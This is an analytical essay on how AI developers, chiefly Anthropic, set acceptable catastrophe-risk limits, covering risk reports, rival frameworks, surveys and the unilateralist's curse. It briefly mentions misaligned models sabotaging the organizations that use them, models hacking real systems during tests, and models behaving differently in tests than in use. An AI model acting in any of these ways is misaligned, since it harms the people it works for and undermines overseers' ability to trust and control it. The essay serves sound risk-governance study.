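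Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months instead of promising to stay below a level of risk. In each report, it must say whether the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to represent the public interest in how the company is run.

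If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its systems add little to the risk from other developers' systems, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own systems add little to it, it must also describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors', what good it does by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

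Under these rules, much depends on whether Anthropic rates the whole risk as low or high. If it rates the risk as low, it does not need the marginal-risk argument, and the two executives can decide without the board's approval. If it rates the risk as high, the executives may need that approval. The same two executives have the final say on whether the risk assessment is adequate.

Anthropic has also made commitments that depend on its position in the race. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the rate of progress in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. (Doubling here means two years' progress in one, so a ninefold yearly improvement would become an 81-fold one.)

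If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay for as long as it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match their case or wait until it can. In other situations, it says it would strongly consider a pause, but it doesn't promise one.

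The limit therefore depends on how close Anthropic's competitors are. A system could be too dangerous to release in June, when Anthropic is ahead, and acceptable in December because a careless rival has caught up, even if nobody has made the system any safer. That might be the right policy if only the total risk to humanity matters, but if each person has a right not to be put at risk by Anthropic, the rival's progress doesn't make the release any more acceptable.

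### What "very low" means

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first report under the new policy. It mainly covered Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model.

| Danger | Anthropic's rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI models sabotage the organizations that use them | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research and progress becomes dangerously fast | Very low |
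| Individuals or small groups get known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups develop new types of weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Most of the benefits it listed come from being a leading AI company, which lets it develop safety methods cheap enough for competitors to copy and warn governments about dangers with the credibility of a company that builds the systems. It also mentioned more direct benefits, such as discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits and tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous four weeks. The company expected to rely more on these benefits as risks rise.

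Nobody outside the company can repeat the test, because neither side of it has a number. "Very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million. In the running example, a risk of one in 10,000 would be acceptable on the existing-people and future-generations views, but a hundred times the limit on the rights view.

Anthropic gives a clue about severity in a footnote, which says it is most concerned about cases of sabotage that would raise the probability of a global catastrophe by 50% or more of its current value. That is an increase of five percentage points if the current probability is 10%, but only 0.05 points if it is 0.1%. Koessler and colleagues warned about this problem with stating increases as a percentage of the baseline.

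The report also uses "absolute risk" in an unusual sense, to mean the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. That risk is worth asking about, and the question is close to the traditional moral test of whether you could accept everyone else acting as you do. A company that passes this test doesn't need to defend itself by pointing to reckless competitors.

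METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed two parts of Anthropic's case. On sabotage, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. It was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. On automated research, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low". A company can't use an unsupported rating to show that it is within a limit, even if the risk is in fact low.

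### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developer's intentions, rose during 2026. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, rated the risk as still very low, but higher than before. In August, the company raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It had no plan to release an even stronger internal model, known as Model 2, but it wasn't slowing its overall development work.

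The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the misalignment rating on a chain of claims. For example, Anthropic thinks a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment across many situations without the company knowing. If one did, Anthropic thinks its precautions would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that each part of the risk is the probability of a kind of misalignment, multiplied by the harm expected if it occurs and by the fraction of that harm that precautions would not prevent.

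Two readers could agree with every sentence of this argument and still disagree about whether the company should go ahead, because they could interpret phrases like "very unlikely" differently. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such misalignment is 1%, the chance that it would lead to catastrophe without precautions is 10%, and the chance that precautions fail is 40%. The risk is then 0.04%, which is below the future-generations view's break-even risk of 0.1%. If "very unlikely" means a 5% chance of misalignment instead, the risk is 0.2%, twice the break-even figure.

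Anthropic seems to have allowed for this to some extent. According to thezvi, Anthropic's claims taken together implied a very low risk, but it rated the risk "low" because it had become less certain of those claims. The higher rating works like a safety margin of unknown size.

The report does contain numbers for new biological weapons. According to thezvi, Anthropic puts the chance that a given group tries to develop such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for each group. With ten groups, the total would be between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50, which matches the overall range thezvi gives. Anthropic thinks the damage could be at least ten times that of COVID-19, but that a pathogen alone is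 unlikely to cause human extinction.

These figures describe how large the danger might be, not how much risk Anthropic would accept. The report doesn't say that a risk of 1 in 50 would be too high or that 1 in 20,000 would be low enough. But the figures let critics say exactly where they disagree. thezvi, for example, thinks the estimates for attempts and use are too low and that 1 in 50 should not be the top of the range.

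Anthropic also changed its mind about one of its earlier ratings. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes how its filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, which led the company to downgrade its own February verdict. (How far such mistakes should affect confidence in a risk estimate is a separate question.)

Anthropic again concluded that its work passes a cost-benefit test. "They would think that," thezvi comments, adding that the company obviously can't be objective about it, but that several of the benefits it claims have some merit.

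The reviews of the August report are also mixed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models, so its commitment to delay when it has a clear lead could now apply.

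Anthropic has revised that threshold twice in 2026. Under the July revision, a model crosses it only if progress actually speeds up, not merely if progress would be much slower without AI. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which it has found hard to define. That may well be true, but thezvi expects that if a leading company's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. A limit restrains a company less if the company can redefine it as it gets close.

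### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's main competitors published frameworks in 2025 that also rely on capability thresholds or test results. None contains a maximum probability of catastrophe.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with "High" capability. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For biological weapons, OpenAI asks how much a model would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline doesn't rise as competitors release stronger models. The company's leadership makes the decisions, with advice from an internal group and oversight from a board committee. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards,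 but it must first publicly announce the change and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses "critical capability levels". A model reaches the first level for biological and similar weapons if its help would add expected harm on a severe scale. Before a model that has reached such a level goes on general release, a governance body must accept a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is low enough. The acceptable amount of risk therefore depends on the people who judge the argument.

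Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of several catastrophic scenarios. It would not release a model that would help significantly but not be enough to enable the scenario. The word "uniquely" makes the threshold depend on marginal risk. If another company's model already makes the same attack possible, Meta's model doesn't uniquely enable it, even if Meta's model would double the number of people who could attempt it.

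xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 does contain numbers. The company's models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons, and should lie in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. These numbers measure behavior in a test, and nobody can convert them into a risk of catastrophe without estimating how many people would misuse the answers and what would happen next. Even as a safeguard, 1 in 20 is weaker than it sounds. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

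| Policy | Numerical limit | What the risk is compared with | Closest moral idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | None | Nothing, with an exception for reckless competitors | A ceiling with exceptions, as in British safety regulation |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | None | Benefits and, if risk is high, competitors' systems | Total benefits against total harms |
| OpenAI | None | Tools from 2021 for biology, with an exception for reckless competitors | A fixed ceiling that can move |
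| Google DeepMind | None | Harm without the model | Limiting expected harm |
| Meta | None | What people could do without the model | Responsibility only for what others don't already make possible |
| xAI | Test scores | Nothing | None in particular |

### What the ways of combining theories would add

These resemblances are loose, because no company says which moral theory it follows. If the company in the running example used expected choiceworthiness, it would have to replace "low" with a number and compare the stakes on its three views. If "low" meant 0.05%, the release would be acceptable under six of the seven ways of comparing the stakes considered earlier, and unacceptable only if all views agree on the gain. If "low" meant 0.5%, the release would be unacceptable under four of the seven.

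The method would also require the company to say whom each benefit helps. Discounts for nonprofits and tools for scientists count in full on the existing-people view, but on the future-generations view they hardly matter unless they make extinction less likely. On the latter view, a safety technique that every competitor copies could be worth more than all of them. Anthropic lists both kinds of benefit together. A reader who cares mainly about future generations should give little weight to benefits like the discounts and tools, and ask for evidence that competitors have copied the safety techniques.

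The conditions on a release would matter more in a moral parliament. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, but describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments. Delegates for the future-generations view would probably demand binding goals in return for agreeing to a release. Delegates for the rights view would want the people at risk to have a say. The nearest thing Anthropic offers is the trust, which can request an outside review of any risk report and must approve the reviewers, but the public doesn't elect the trust's members.

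The fallback would also matter. In the ordinary case, the two executives decide and the board finds out afterwards, so a disagreement doesn't stop the release. When the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the company needs approval, so the release can't go ahead if the board or trust can't agree. The more cautious delegates would prefer to require approval whenever the estimated risk exceeds a number fixed in advance, whatever argument the executives use.

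### What executives' probabilities tell us

Some people try to infer a company's limit from its leaders' estimates of the risk. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI at 25%. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has put the chance of the annihilation of humanity at about 20%. Both went on building frontier systems, which might suggest that they accept risks of 20% or more, hundreds of times the break-even risk on the future-generations view.

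This doesn't follow, because these are estimates of the risk from everyone's AI. (Amodei's figure may also cover outcomes less bad than extinction.) To find out what risk an executive accepts, we need to know what they think would happen if their company stopped. Two executives could both tell a journalist that the probability of catastrophe is roughly 10%, yet accept very different added risks. If one expects a 9.5% risk with their company and 10% without it, they think their work lowers the risk by half a percentage point, and they could keep going even if they thought an added risk of one in a billion was too much. If the other expects a 10% risk with their company and 9% without it, they accept an added risk of one percentage point.

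An executive is unlikely to be certain whether the company raises or lowers the risk. Suppose the executive thinks there is a 60% chance that the company lowers the risk by half a point and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by one point, perhaps by making competitors hurry. On average, the company then raises the risk by 0.1 points (0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5), which equals the whole break-even risk on the future-generations view. The executive can honestly say that the company is probably making the world safer, but is still accepting that added risk.

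The comparison also assumes that only the total risk matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 9.5% consists of 3% from the company's own systems and 6.5% from everyone else's, and that the others would have posed a 10% risk without the company. The company then imposes a 3% risk on everybody to remove a 3.5% risk that others would have imposed. If only the total matters, this is an improvement. But many people who believe in rights think nobody may kill one person to stop someone else from killing two, and they could object to the 3% for the same reason. An executive who uses the marginal-risk argument has therefore already taken a side on one of the moral questions in doubt.

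A company's warnings to investors are even less informative. Before going public, Anthropic warned that its models might develop too fast for it to adopt adequate safety measures, according to the Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning shows that Anthropic doesn't consider the chance negligible, but not how large it thinks the chance is or how much risk it would accept.

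### Anthropic's six-week delay

A company's actions, particularly expensive ones, may be better evidence of its limits than its statements. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to the latest model's public release, with limits on its use by employees, and quotes Amodei as saying that the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

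Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reported that Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models. It did so because its filters against misuse didn't yet meet the standard it believed more capable models needed. It had also limited its employees' use of one model while it tested the model further and improved its monitoring.

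These decisions show that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue and time for safety, but not how much risk it would accept. Under the earlier rule for delays, the benefit of waiting is the reduction in risk multiplied by the stakes. Suppose a delay reduces the value of a successful release by 1%. If the stakes are 1,000 times the release's original value, as on the future-generations view, a company should wait if the delay lowers the risk by more than one in 100,000. If the stakes are only twice that value, as on the existing-people view, it should wait only if the delay lowers the risk by more than half a percentage point. A company that thinks its next model is quite dangerous and cares little about future people could therefore choose the same six-week delay as one that thinks the model is very safe and cares enormously about future people.

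A delay also doesn't mean that the risk was above the company's limit, since a safety improvement that requires little sacrifice can be worth waiting for even when the risk is below it. The delay may also have had other motives. Several companies' models had hacked real systems during tests that summer, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before the announcement, so another incident would have been expensive regardless of the company's views on extinction risk.

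The delay may also have set progress back by less than six weeks. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If so, the precaution required little sacrifice, and a company with almost any moral view might have taken it.

The pause in releases is stronger evidence, because Anthropic compared its filters with a standard and held models back when the filters fell short. Outsiders could learn much more if Anthropic published the standard and the results that would end the pause. They would learn the most if the company held back a finished model while a competitor overtook it.

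### Every competitor can say this

Any company that thinks it is more careful than the others can make the marginal-risk argument, and critics answer that every company thinks so. In a simple model, the companies can't all be right. Suppose five companies have equal shares of the market, and the total risk is the average of the risks each would create if it had the whole market. Our company would create a risk of 7.5% and each of the other four 10%, so the average is 9.5%. If our company left, the risk would rise to 10%, but if one of the others left, it would fall to about 9.4%. In this model, a company can make the argument truthfully only if it is safer than the average of the rest, which rules out the most dangerous company.

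A company may be right about its own effect on the risk and still be part of a worse outcome. Suppose the risk would be 1% if all five companies stopped. Each safe company does better by continuing if the others won't change what they do, and the result is a risk of 9.5% that none of them would have chosen. The argument can justify a company's decision not to stop alone, but not its opposition to an agreement under which they all stop.

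The model also leaves out how companies affect one another's speed. In its February report, Anthropic called this effect a "meaningful" caveat to its low ratings. Competitors can train their models on its models' outputs, and its success attracts investment to the whole industry. thezvi thinks pressure from Anthropic has had a large effect on OpenAI. If being at the frontier makes everyone's dangerous systems arrive sooner, the 9.5% estimate has to include the resulting risk, and may then exceed 10%.

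In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, prefers honesty about constraints to promises a company won't keep, but worries that competitors will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That would undermine Anthropic's case, which depends partly on other companies copying its good practices. If they copy the marginal-risk argument instead, Anthropic's influence makes the industry less safe.

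Public criticism has grown too. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners, signed a statement about Anthropic's risk-taking, which was published the day before the company sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Hiscott and Hendrycks work for the organization that led the statement. A valuation that high gives Anthropic a strong financial incentive to believe the marginal-risk argument, though it doesn't make the argument false.

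According to Johnson, Amodei replies that Anthropic's strategy is to show that responsible practices are possible and to use market-like forces to spread them, not to beat less careful companies in a race. He has also called for a law that would let a federal center decide when AI companies must pause.

Support for such a law is a reasonable test of a company's sincerity. A company that continues only because stopping alone would do no good should want a rule that stops everybody, and be willing to spend money and political influence to get one. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to report its efforts to encourage regulation, but only when Anthropic both finds that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on the marginal-risk argument. A stricter policy would require the company to publish its estimates of the risk if it continues and the risk if it stops, so that competitors and critics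 could dispute them.

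## Checking who set the numbers and how wrong they could be

Suppose the company in the running example publishes its limit with every input behind it, which no developer has yet done. All the numbers here are invented. The company reports credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in the existing-people, future-generations and rights views, with stakes of 1, 1,000 and 1. Expected choiceworthiness then gives a limit of 0.17%. The company estimates that its next system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, so the release seems to pass easily.

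The arithmetic is correct, but a reader could still ask what entitles the company to use its own credences and whether anyone can know that a risk is as low as one in a million.

### One person's doubt and many people's disagreement

Suppose an executive has a credence of 0.3 in the rights view. The formulas would give the same limit if nobody were unsure, but 40% of the world's people firmly held the existing-people view, 30% the future-generations view and 30% the rights view. An unsure executive who acts against the rights view overrules only their own doubt, but in the divided world the company would overrule 2.4 billion people and expose them to the risk they object to.

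A company has good reasons to settle its own moral doubts. Even if the law allows a release, somebody at the company has to decide whether to go ahead, and that person needs a view about what matters. No existing body can decide on behalf of everyone a catastrophe would kill. A national vote would leave out most of them, and no vote can include people not yet born.

In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) considers a similar defense of Anthropic, that someone has to decide and the company is at least deciding thoughtfully. Abiri answers that this confuses transparency with legitimacy. The essay is about the principles that govern how Anthropic's models behave, but the point applies equally to risk limits, because people don't authorize a company to endanger them by reading its careful reasons for doing so. Abiri's earlier *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) suggests giving ordinary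 people a say through public hearings, citizen assemblies and online consultations.

Government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk in aviation, nuclear energy, food and pharmaceuticals, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds*. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that AI technologists are setting risk tolerances themselves, in place of democratic deliberation.

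Most experts also seem to oppose letting AI companies set thresholds alone. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 166 of the 379 experts invited in autumn 2024 from government, business, universities and civil society. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds had the lowest average rating, −1.43, and the equivalent statement about governments averaged −0.42. Respondents strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56).

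The same experts were not enthusiastic about asking the public, though. Basing thresholds on people's preferences seems to have been the least popular of nine ways to justify them. The survey also had no question about whether thresholds are a good idea, so we can't conclude from it that experts want anybody to set a numerical limit.

A company may have selfish reasons to share the decision. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) argues that democratic processes can help a company handle controversial trade-offs and show others that it means well. That could matter in a race, where each developer suspects the others of recklessness.

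A company's own credences are a good enough reason for it to set a stricter risk limit than the public demands, but a poor reason to set a looser one, because people who never shared those credences would then bear the risk. A company could respect both points by releasing a system only if the risk is below both its own limit and one set by a body with public authority. This would sometimes block a system that would have cured people, but the company would not be alone in deciding whether the cures were worth the risk.

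### What the public would accept

If the public's view matters, someone has to find out what it is. The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence asked 933 Australians in 2025, and the psychologist Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, described the results in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026):

- 94% expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
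- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a delay of 50 years.
- Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.
- 23% trust technology companies to make AI safe.

The third answer is the most useful for setting a limit because it reveals something about the ratio of loss to gain without mentioning any moral theory. A person with 40 years left who cared only about life expectancy would accept up to a one-in-three risk of death to gain 20 more years. Anyone who weighs outcomes by their probability and refuses at 1% must think the catastrophe is more than 99 times as bad as the benefits are good. The answer about delay also suggests that respondents give the loss more weight than the gain. Most would wait even though, in Bostrom's simplest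 model, a ten-year delay lowers the average person's chance of living to see the benefits by about 22 percentage points and removes only 4.5 points of risk.

They may not have been thinking of 1,400-year lives, and some may not believe that AI would solve climate change. People who distrust AI companies might refuse any bargain with them. A long delay is also easy to support in a survey that doesn't describe the delay's downsides.

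The answers are also hard to turn into one number because the risk people accept may depend on how the question is framed. Noetel puts deaths from commercial flights at about 150 a year. For human extinction, 150 expected deaths a year means a yearly risk of about 1 in 53 million. If the half who didn't reject the 1% gamble would take it, many of the people who expect aviation-level safety would also accept a one-off risk about 500,000 times as high in return for large enough benefits. People probably think of a product when asked about aviation-level safety and a bargain when asked about the gamble. A company would quote the gamble answers to support a high limit, while a campaigner would use the aviation answers to support a low one. Noetel, who argues for regulation, presents the aviation answers first.

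The headline claim that AI is 4,000 times riskier than Australians expect depends on forecasts as well as on the survey. Noetel cites forecasters who put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. If their estimates are wrong, the 4,000 figure is wrong too, even if the survey measured public opinion perfectly.

Some polls measure only how large people think the risk is, not how much of it they would accept. In October 2025 the polling company Roy Morgan surveyed 1,413 Australians, and one in four said that AI presents a risk of human extinction within two decades. Answers also depend heavily on who is asked. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, while the audience at a Harvard event gave a median of around 50% to a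 similar question. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the subject, so its answer is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

People who build AI may also tolerate more risk than most people. *Support for AI Development* (2024) asked people to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and those with higher scores supported AI development more. The study didn't compare AI executives with everyone else. But if people who start AI companies do tolerate more risk than average, limits based on their own attitudes will be looser than the public would choose.

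### What philosophers believe

A company might prefer to get its credences from professional ethicists. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* (Bourget and Chalmers) reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show how the 1,741 who answered the question about ethical theories were divided. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| Theory | Accept or lean toward it | Chose only this theory |
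|---|---|---|
| Deontology (duties and rights) | 32% | 20% |
| Consequentialism (results alone matter) | 31% | 21% |
| Virtue ethics (good character) | 37% | 25% |
| Other | 34% | Not given |

The survey is good evidence that philosophers haven't settled on one moral theory, so a company that claimed to be 95% sure of one would need to explain what most philosophers have missed. But the company can't take its credences directly from the survey, because a philosopher who leans toward deontology may be 51% or 99% confident in it. Virtue ethics also has no obvious break-even risk.

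The survey also has no question about population ethics or about how much risk is acceptable. A consequentialist could count only people now alive or every future generation. Suppose the company gives the rights view a credence of 0.3, close to the share for deontology, and ignores virtue ethics. If it divides the remaining 0.7 equally between the existing-people view and the future-generations view, the vote on limits described earlier sets the limit at 0.1%. If it gives them 0.6 and 0.1 instead, the vote sets the limit at 50%. The survey is equally consistent with both splits.

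Philosophers' answers about particular cases may help more. In a survey, 63% said they would turn a runaway trolley away from five people and toward one, but only 22% would push a man off a bridge to stop it. Most of those who respect rights therefore seem willing to let some people die as a side effect of saving more. An AI catastrophe would also be a side effect, so a company shouldn't assume that everyone who believes in rights would forbid a small risk of one. But the comparison is weaker for the many releases that would mainly make life more convenient, because turning the trolley saves lives.

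Philosophers were also asked whether they would choose immortality, and 45% said yes while 41% said no. Immortality differs from a 1,400-year life, but the near-even split is a reason not to assume that everyone would consider Bostrom's extra centuries worth a large gamble.

Of the philosophers who answered, 70% think two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. If they are right, a company can defend its credences as reasonable without showing that someone else's different credences are any less reasonable. Even with better arguments, people would still need a fair way to decide between them.

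### When the argument itself may be wrong

The company says the risk from its system is one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is really the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A)

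Suppose there is a 1% chance that the company's reasoning is wrong, and a 5% risk of catastrophe if it is. The full probability is then

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,000. That is 500 times the company's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the company improved its safeguards until the same argument gave one in a billion, the full probability would still be about 1 in 2,000.

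A company needs to add an allowance for mistakes to its estimate rather than multiply the estimate by a safety margin. If it assumed its figure might be ten times too low, it would use 1 in 100,000, which is still 50 times lower than the full probability.

The paper's original example is a report that puts a risk at one in a billion. If the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in a thousand if it is, the overall probability becomes just over one in a million. Both assumed figures may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite a model in which between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of the cases studied, although lives depend on it. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about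 11% of statistical results contained errors, though most of these were slips in rounding or copying.

The Large Hadron Collider is an extreme example of this gap. Before it started, some people feared that it might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No chain of human reasoning is that reliable, so the paper concludes that the upper limit on the collider's risk depended mostly on the chance that the safety assessment was flawed.

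To estimate that chance, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a background theory, a model that applies it to the case, and the calculations, all of which must be adequate. For an AI system, the theory might be about how training shapes the system's aims, and the model might be a list of ways it could cause a disaster. With invented probabilities of 95% each for the theory and the list and 99% for the calculations, the chance that all three are adequate is about 89%. If the risk of disaster is 5% when any of them fails, the overall probability of disaster is about 1 in 190, three times the company's limit.

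For the chance of a flaw, 1% seems a low guess given Anthropic's record, which includes the disabled biological-weapons filters and the February rating that METR found inadequately supported. Neither problem shows that the risk was high, but a risk calculation leaves out mistakes that nobody has noticed, such as a filter being off.

The risk if the argument fails is even harder to estimate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Both figures are about AI in general, so neither is the right one for a single release. If the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, increasing the risk given a flaw from 0.1% to 50% raises the full probability from about 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 200.

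If a risk is estimated at one in a million, a flawed argument could have understated it by a lot but overstated it by at most one in a million. For ordinary risks, the error could be large in either direction.

Ord and colleagues also reply to the worry that nobody could ever show a risk to be small, pointing out that a second, independent argument helps a great deal. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the full probability in the example falls to about 1 in 170,000. But independence is hard to achieve, since two safety arguments for an AI system may both assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If there is a 0.5% chance that a shared assumption like this is false, the full probability can't fall much below 1 in 4,000, however many arguments rely on it.

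In the running example, a risk of 1 in 2,000 is 0.05%, so the release still passes the company's limit of 0.17%. But that risk is 500 times higher than a limit of one in a million would allow. If the risk is 5% when the company's reasoning is wrong, meeting the stricter limit would require a chance of error below 1 in 50,000, and nobody can currently show that an argument for a frontier model's safety is that reliable. A company that announces such a strict limit and then claims to meet it by calculation has probably ignored the chance that its reasoning is wrong.

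### Five developers and one bad judgment

So far only one company has been judging the system. Suppose five developers can each release a system with the same dangerous ability, that it is in fact unsafe, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this can happen even if everyone involved cares only about the common good. Whoever is most optimistic acts, however cautious the others are. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares it to the winner's curse at auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

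To bring the total chance down to 10%, each developer would have to cut its error rate to about 2%. A process that is careful enough when there is only one developer can therefore be too careless when there are five. If all five relied on the same faulty test, they would tend to make the same mistake, and the total would be closer to 10% than to 41%. Real developers' errors partly overlap, which puts the total somewhere between the two.

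A developer can allow for the curse by asking what the others concluded. Suppose a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and each of five developers judges it correctly 90% of the time. A developer that knows only its own favorable verdict should be 90% confident that the system is safe. If it learns that the other four independently reached the opposite verdict, its confidence should fall to about 0.14%.

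The developers could also agree to release a system only if at least three of the five think it is safe. The chance of releasing an unsafe system then falls from 41% to 0.9%, and the chance of holding back a safe one is also 0.9%. Requiring all five to agree would nearly eliminate unsafe releases but would block 41% of safe ones. This favors a majority rule if the two mistakes are about equally bad, and a stricter rule if releasing an unsafe system would cause extinction.

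Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in such cases. A LessWrong post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that the problem is much smaller for people who already take it into account. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support the principle. This concession weakens the principle less for extinction than for other risks, because anyone looking back over history lives in a world where no gamble with extinction has failed. The LessWrong post's argument is stronger in theory than in practice, since a company with customers waiting may find it easy to believe that its rivals are merely timid.

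The curse also applies to moral judgments. Suppose the five companies estimate the risk perfectly but use different limits: one in a million, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.17% and 50%. The company with the 50% limit will release a system with a 10% risk. The other four companies' careful moral reasoning can prevent this only if it also changes what the fifth is allowed to do.

### Finding the inputs that decide the answer

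People who choose the inputs for a risk limit can usually tell which choices would favor a release. Schuett and colleagues report that many experts expect companies to underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. The same bias can affect the credences, the scale for comparing theories, and the choice of alternative to release, without any single choice looking dishonest.

Changing one published input at a time can expose this, as the table shows for the running example. The table starts from the limit of 0.17% and a risk of 0.05%, which includes the allowance for flawed reasoning. The changes are invented too.

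| Input | Company's choice | Changed to | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in the existing-people view | 0.4 | 0.2, with the rest going to the future-generations view | Limit 0.12% | Release |
| Rule for combining theories | Expected choiceworthiness | Weighted median | Limit 0.1% | Release |
| Loss on the future-generations view | 999 | 9,990 | Limit 0.017% | Don't release |
| Stakes on the rights view | 1 | 1,000,000 | Limit 2.7 in a million | Don't release |
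| Chance that the safety reasoning is flawed | 1% | 5% | Risk 0.25% | Don't release |
| Alternative to releasing now | Never releasing | Releasing in six months at a risk of 0.03% | Waiting is better if it costs less than 12% of the release's value | Probably wait |

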